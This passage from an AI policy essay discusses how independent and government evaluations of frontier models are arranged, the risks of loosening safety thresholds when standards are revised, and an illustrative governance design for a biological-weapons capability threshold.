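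A delay matters more in AI than in banking because AI models change quickly. Redactions are sometimes necessary, since a report on biological weapons could be dangerous, but readers can't judge a redaction they don't know about. An evaluator could at least state how much the company removed and whether the missing material affects the conclusion.

Both arrangements depend on the developer's continued consent. METR now works inside both companies, which should help it compare them, but a mistake in its methods could affect both. Neither arrangement gives the evaluators power over the criteria. They can report that a threshold is out of date, but the company decides whether to change it.

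Governments have access too, mostly by agreement. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or something similar. The EU code goes further and requires outside evaluation of the most capable models, though it allows exceptions, such as when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

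### Objections to frequent revision

Any review can also loosen a standard. AI developers have often relaxed their frameworks when revising them, and American environmental groups currently prefer an overdue air-quality review to a hostile one. Some loosening is justified. The British film board, for example, learned from its consultations that people found its rule on solvent misuse too strict.

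One answer is to make a standard harder to loosen than to tighten. The EU AI Act does this for its list of high-risk uses. To remove a use, the Commission has to show that it no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection. Company frameworks have no equivalent rule.

Frequent changes also make results harder to compare. The Punto's drop from five stars in 2005 to none in 2017 would mislead a buyer who didn't know that the test had changed. Running the old and new tests side by side for a time solves most of this problem.

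The cost to smaller companies is harder to avoid. Suppose a full round of tests costs $3 million and a developer has to run it twice a year. That $6 million would be 0.06% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, but 12% for one with $50 million. California limits the problem by applying its framework requirement only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A public body could also pay for shared tests.

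Large companies have another advantage, because they can afford to lobby at every review. McCray and colleagues speculate that public interest groups may oppose regular reviews for this reason, while regulated companies prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that keeps changing. Reviews that focus on a few technical questions would be cheaper for everyone to follow than reviews that reopen the whole standard.

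### A design for one danger

The following design combines several of these mechanisms to address one danger, which is that a model could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new biological weapon. The numbers are invented, except for the trigger, which comes from the calculation above.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Principle | A developer must apply the strongest safeguards unless it can show that the model is well below specialist level |
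| Test | 100 secret tasks, with the limit at three-quarters of the specialists' average score |
| Interval | Every six months, on February 1 and August 1 |
| Trigger | An early review if any model scores 45%, or after a serious incident or near miss |
| Evidence | A panel of outside evaluators with standing access, whom the developer doesn't choose |
| Decision-maker | A named official at a public regulator, within 45 days of the review's start |
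| If nobody decides | Earlier clearances expire and the strongest safeguards apply |
| Public record | Scores on the old and new tests, the reasons for the decision, any dissent and the extent of redactions, within 30 days |

Suppose specialists average 80% on the first test, which puts the limit at 60%. In February, the best model scores 30% and the official clears it. In April, a new model scores 48%. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the model's true score could be as high as 58%. That is just under the limit, so the official clears this model too. But 48% is above the trigger, so the panel starts an early review instead of waiting for August.

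The panel introduces a harder test that it had held in reserve. Specialists average 60% on it, so the new limit is 45%. The older model scores 15% and the newer one 30%. The tasks stay secret, but anyone reading the public record can see that the newer model is ahead on both tests. They can also see that it reached 60% of the specialists' average on the old test but only 50% on the new one, and can ask whether the new test is too lenient.

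Suppose the developer argues for raising the limit from three-quarters of the specialists' average to nine-tenths. The official may agree only after publishing the case for the change, asking the panel for a written opinion and allowing 60 days for comments. The new limit would apply only to models not yet submitted for testing, so no company could get the definition changed just before its own result.

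The EU could come closest to running this design today, because its AI Office already receives developers' frameworks and model reports and has had enforcement powers since August 2026. In the US, no federal body has the authority to make the final decision, so a developer would have to agree to it by contract. Either version would need enough specialists to write the tasks and agree on how to grade the answers.
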